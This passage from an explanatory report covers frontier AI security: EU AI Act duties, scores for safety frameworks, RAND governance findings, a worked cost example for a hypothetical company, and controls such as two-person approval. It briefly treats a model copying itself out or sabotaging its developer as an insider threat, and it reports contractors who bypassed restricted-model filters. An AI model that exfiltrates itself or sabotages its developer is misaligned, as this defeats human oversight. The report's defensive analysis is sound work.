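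The European Union's AI Act goes further on security by requiring companies to provide adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models and the buildings and equipment that hold them. This duty began on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce it a year later. Companies have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market when the duty began. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. At Anthropic's revenue rate in the third quarter of 2026, 3 per cent would be about $2 billion.

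A company can show that it complies by following the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Under the code, each company sets a security goal that identifies the attackers it will defend against, including "non-state external threats, insider threats, and other expected threat actors". The code does not name states, so each company has to decide whether it expects a state to attack. xAI's longer list therefore goes beyond the code's minimum.

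The code also treats a model that copies itself out or sabotages its developer as an insider threat. This probably explains why OpenAI lists sandboxes in the same part of its framework as staff screening. *Safety & Security Framework* (2025), a sample policy that follows the code, includes encrypting unreleased weights. Companies must normally report a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model, including theft of its weights, within five days, even if it injured no one. They do not have to apply the code's security measures to a model less capable than one anyone can already download.

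None of these three sets of rules has a requirement aimed at customers who distil a model. User data falls mostly under privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which often requires a company to report a leak within 72 hours. A company that obeyed every AI-specific rule could therefore still have weak protection against distillation and leaks of user data, both of which have already caused losses.

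### How much do the promises commit companies to?

California fines a company for breaking its own framework, so what the state can enforce depends on the framework's wording. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examines how much these documents commit companies to do. It turns practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power into 65 weighted criteria, scores 12 companies on each, and publishes the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 scores.

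The criteria cover how a company identifies risks, analyses them, reduces them and assigns responsibility for them. Anthropic scored highest, with 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, with 8 per cent; the median was 18 per cent. A company that adopted the best practice already in use among the 12 companies on each criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median.

Most of the companies scored near zero on finding risks that nobody had listed in advance. None scored above 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept. Seven had not committed to involving internal auditors. Many frameworks relied on phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate". OpenAI still promises "appropriate security mitigations" in its 2026 framework, and it would be hard to prove in court that a mitigation was inappropriate.

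Stelling and colleagues scored what companies had written down, which may differ from what they do. They checked whether a commitment was present more than whether it was good, and they had to use judgement. Their scale also covers how companies manage every kind of catastrophic risk, so Anthropic's score of 34 per cent does not measure how well it guards its weights. Anthropic, DeepMind and xAI have since issued new versions of their policies.

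The low scores are nevertheless a problem for laws that depend on frameworks. Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what would violate California's rule. A company runs much less legal risk if it promises reasonable care than if it promises to require two people's approval for every copy of its weights. The law may therefore encourage vague promises. Anthropic has argued that transparency rules should make it an explicit offence to lie about following a framework or to punish employees who raise concerns. That would help with dishonest companies, but an honest company could still promise very little.

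### What other dangerous industries do

Other industries also hold things whose theft or misuse could hurt the public. In the RAND study *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) examined seven American systems for making companies follow security rules, including those for nuclear, chemical and health-care organisations, and interviewed experts from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity. They found that a working system has four elements, and that security gaps are more common where any of these is weak.

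Someone needs the authority, money and expertise to run the system. When Congress let the federal programme for securing high-risk chemical plants expire in July 2023, the programme's inspectors lost their power to enforce its rules. For AI, Mitch and colleagues describe a new institute that Congress would have to create within the US Department of Commerce. The institute would need to recruit scarce specialists whom AI companies also want.

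Security requirements should tell companies what they must protect and from whom. The US nuclear regulator describes the attackers that a power plant must be able to repel, so plants do not have to decide for themselves which attackers to expect. An equivalent rule for AI could require the weights of certain models to be safe from standard state operations. The proposed institute's requirements would combine fixed rules with goals that each company could meet in its own way, and would include protection against states.

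*Verification.* Nuclear inspectors stage mock attacks on power plants to test the guards. For AI companies, the study suggests audits, in-person inspections, test attacks by government hackers and protection for whistleblowers. California's law is weakest on verification, since outsiders learn about a company's security mainly from what the company publishes.

*Enforcement.* US health regulators can fine a hospital more for wilful neglect than for an honest mistake. Mitch and colleagues suggest a similar scale for AI, ranging from a plan to correct the fault to an order to suspend operations. Possible suspension would matter far more than a $1 million fine to a company that earns billions of dollars a month.

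The study compares this government-run system with three lighter ones. In one, the government would buy AI only from companies that met its security standards, so the standards would not bind companies willing to give up federal customers. In another, the industry would certify its own members. The lightest would rely on voluntary cooperation, such as sharing intelligence about attackers. The study rates the government-run system best for security and compliance but worst for the burden on companies. These ratings are the researchers' judgements about systems that do not yet exist.

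It is unclear how much of this transfers to AI, because a nuclear plant changes slowly and an AI company may release several models in a year. A detailed rule about where to keep model weights could be out of date before inspectors finished their first round of visits. Requirements that specify the attacker a company must withstand would last longer, since the company would have to update its own methods to keep meeting them. The regulator would then need people skilled enough to test the company with realistic attacks.

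### Ranking two threats

Even a strict law would leave a company to decide what to do first. Quillmere could start by estimating how much expected loss each dollar of security would prevent:

saving per dollar = (chance of an attack × loss × share of the risk removed) ÷ cost

Suppose Quillmere is comparing a breach at one of its vendors with a state stealing its weights. The controls against each threat would halve its chance of happening. The figures are invented, and the chances and costs are for one year.

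| | Vendor breach | State theft, counting Quillmere's loss | State theft, counting everyone's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance without new controls | 30% | 5% | 5% |
| Loss if it happens | $200 million | $5 billion | $100 billion |
| Expected loss | $60 million | $250 million | $5 billion |
| Cost of controls | $20 million | $400 million | $400 million |
| Expected loss prevented | $30 million | $125 million | $2.5 billion |
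| Saving per dollar | $1.50 | $0.31 | $6.25 |

State theft is the bigger threat to Quillmere, with an expected loss more than four times that from the vendor. If Quillmere counts only its own losses, it should still deal with the vendor first, because that saves $1.50 per dollar spent, compared with 31 cents for stopping the state. Ranking threats by expected loss alone can therefore misdirect spending. If Quillmere counts the harm to everyone, state theft comes first by both expected loss and savings per dollar.

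Quillmere would know least about the 5 per cent figure, so it should check how much depends on it. Counting only Quillmere's own losses, the expensive controls would pay for themselves only if the yearly chance of state theft were at least 16 per cent. Counting society's losses, they would be a better choice than the vendor controls at any chance above 1.2 per cent, so state theft would still come first even if Quillmere's estimate were four times too high. The $100 billion figure matters just as much, and nobody has a good way to estimate it.

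The result also changes if the $400 million is a one-off cost. If it paid for a secure building that worked for five years, the building would prevent $625 million of Quillmere's expected losses, or $1.56 for each dollar spent. Quillmere should then pay for both sets of controls. A security team's budget request should therefore separate one-off costs from annual costs.

A real breach may do much less damage than the example assumes. In April 2026 Anthropic learned that contractors at companies that label its data had exploited a flaw to get an API key. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that they used models outside their assigned work. These included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most restricted models, which was running without the filters that block dangerous biology. The route stayed open for several weeks, but the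 loss was apparently small. Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of finding out, and nobody took weights or customer data.

### Basic defences first, or state-level security now?

People who want basic defences first can point to past security failures that were cheap to fix, such as DeepSeek's open database, OpenAI's shared login details and the leaked key to xAI's models. States also use such openings, so a shielded building will not help much if a vendor keeps a copy of the weights on an ordinary server. A company also cannot reach SL4 until it meets SL2.

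The main reason to start on state-level security now is that the work could take years. By Ladish's reading of RAND, the research for SL5 alone might take up to five. In the example, suppose the controls against state theft take three years to build. If Quillmere waits three years before starting, it faces a 5 per cent risk instead of 2.5 per cent for three extra years, which adds roughly $375 million to its own expected losses and $7.5 billion to everyone's. Waiting also postpones $1.2 billion of spending, so Quillmere's finance director would probably choose to wait, although starting immediately would be better for society.

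Each side can object to how the other would use staff. A specialist who spends the year designing a shielded data centre can't spend that time replacing old passwords. But if urgent repairs always come first, the long project may never begin, because new repairs will keep coming up.

The two programmes conflict less than they seem to, because they need different things in their first year. Basic defences need staff time and the authority to interrupt other teams. State-level security needs designs, a site, hardware research and talks with the government, most of which cost far less than the finished system. Quillmere should fix its known weaknesses immediately and assign state-level security to a small, separate team, with a budget that nobody can divert to those fixes.

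A company should not be expected to pay for the whole project voluntarily. In the example, the controls cost $400 million a year and save Quillmere $125 million, so a government that wanted them would have to contribute at least $275 million a year or make them compulsory. Anthropic's decision to fund security research without promising to reach a level of security that can withstand state attackers is consistent with this reasoning.

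### Measures that work against several threats

The ranking above treats each threat separately, but one control often helps with several. Suppose one of the five percentage points of state risk comes through vendors. If the $20 million vendor controls also halve that part, they prevent another $25 million of expected loss to Quillmere and $500 million to society. Each dollar then saves Quillmere $2.75 and society $26.50. The vendor controls now come first for both, and the $400 million programme is still well worth having for society.

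Quillmere would therefore do better to rank measures than threats. Anthropic's October 2024 security plan includes several measures with this advantage, such as decoy weights and checks on outside software. The table adds some from earlier sections.

| Measure | Threats it helps against | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A second person approves access to weights | Stolen passwords, dishonest or threatened staff, AI agents | Two people working together |
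| Keys that expire quickly and open one system | Careless staff, vendor breaches, criminals, AI agents | An attacker who acts within the hour |
| Tight limits on outbound data | States, criminals, insiders or agents copying weights | Algorithmic insights, which take up very little space |
| Logs that nobody under investigation can edit | Insiders, intruders, AI agents, sabotage | Theft that looks like ordinary work |
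| Decoy files that look like weights | Anyone searching the network without permission | Someone who knows where the real file is |
| Checks on outside software before installation | Criminals and states that attack through suppliers | Malicious code that the checks do not recognise |
| Early deletion of user data | Hackers, insiders, careless vendors, AI agents | Whatever the company still keeps |

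Requiring a second person's approval is probably the best place to start. Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* describes a version in which nobody has permanent access to the most important systems. An engineer who needs access asks a colleague, gives a reason and gets it for a limited time. Large technology companies already use this method against advanced attackers and insiders, and Anthropic argues that even new AI companies without large budgets can adopt it. The method slows engineers down, and it protects nothing if the colleague approves every request without reading it.

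Anthropic's 2024 plan also included regular sweeps of its premises for hidden surveillance equipment. A sweep would find a recorder like the one at OpenAI whether or not a foreign spy had planted it.

None of these measures does much against distillation, so Quillmere would have to pay separately for defences such as identity checks. It could rank those defences with the same formula, counting the honest customers they turn away as part of the cost.
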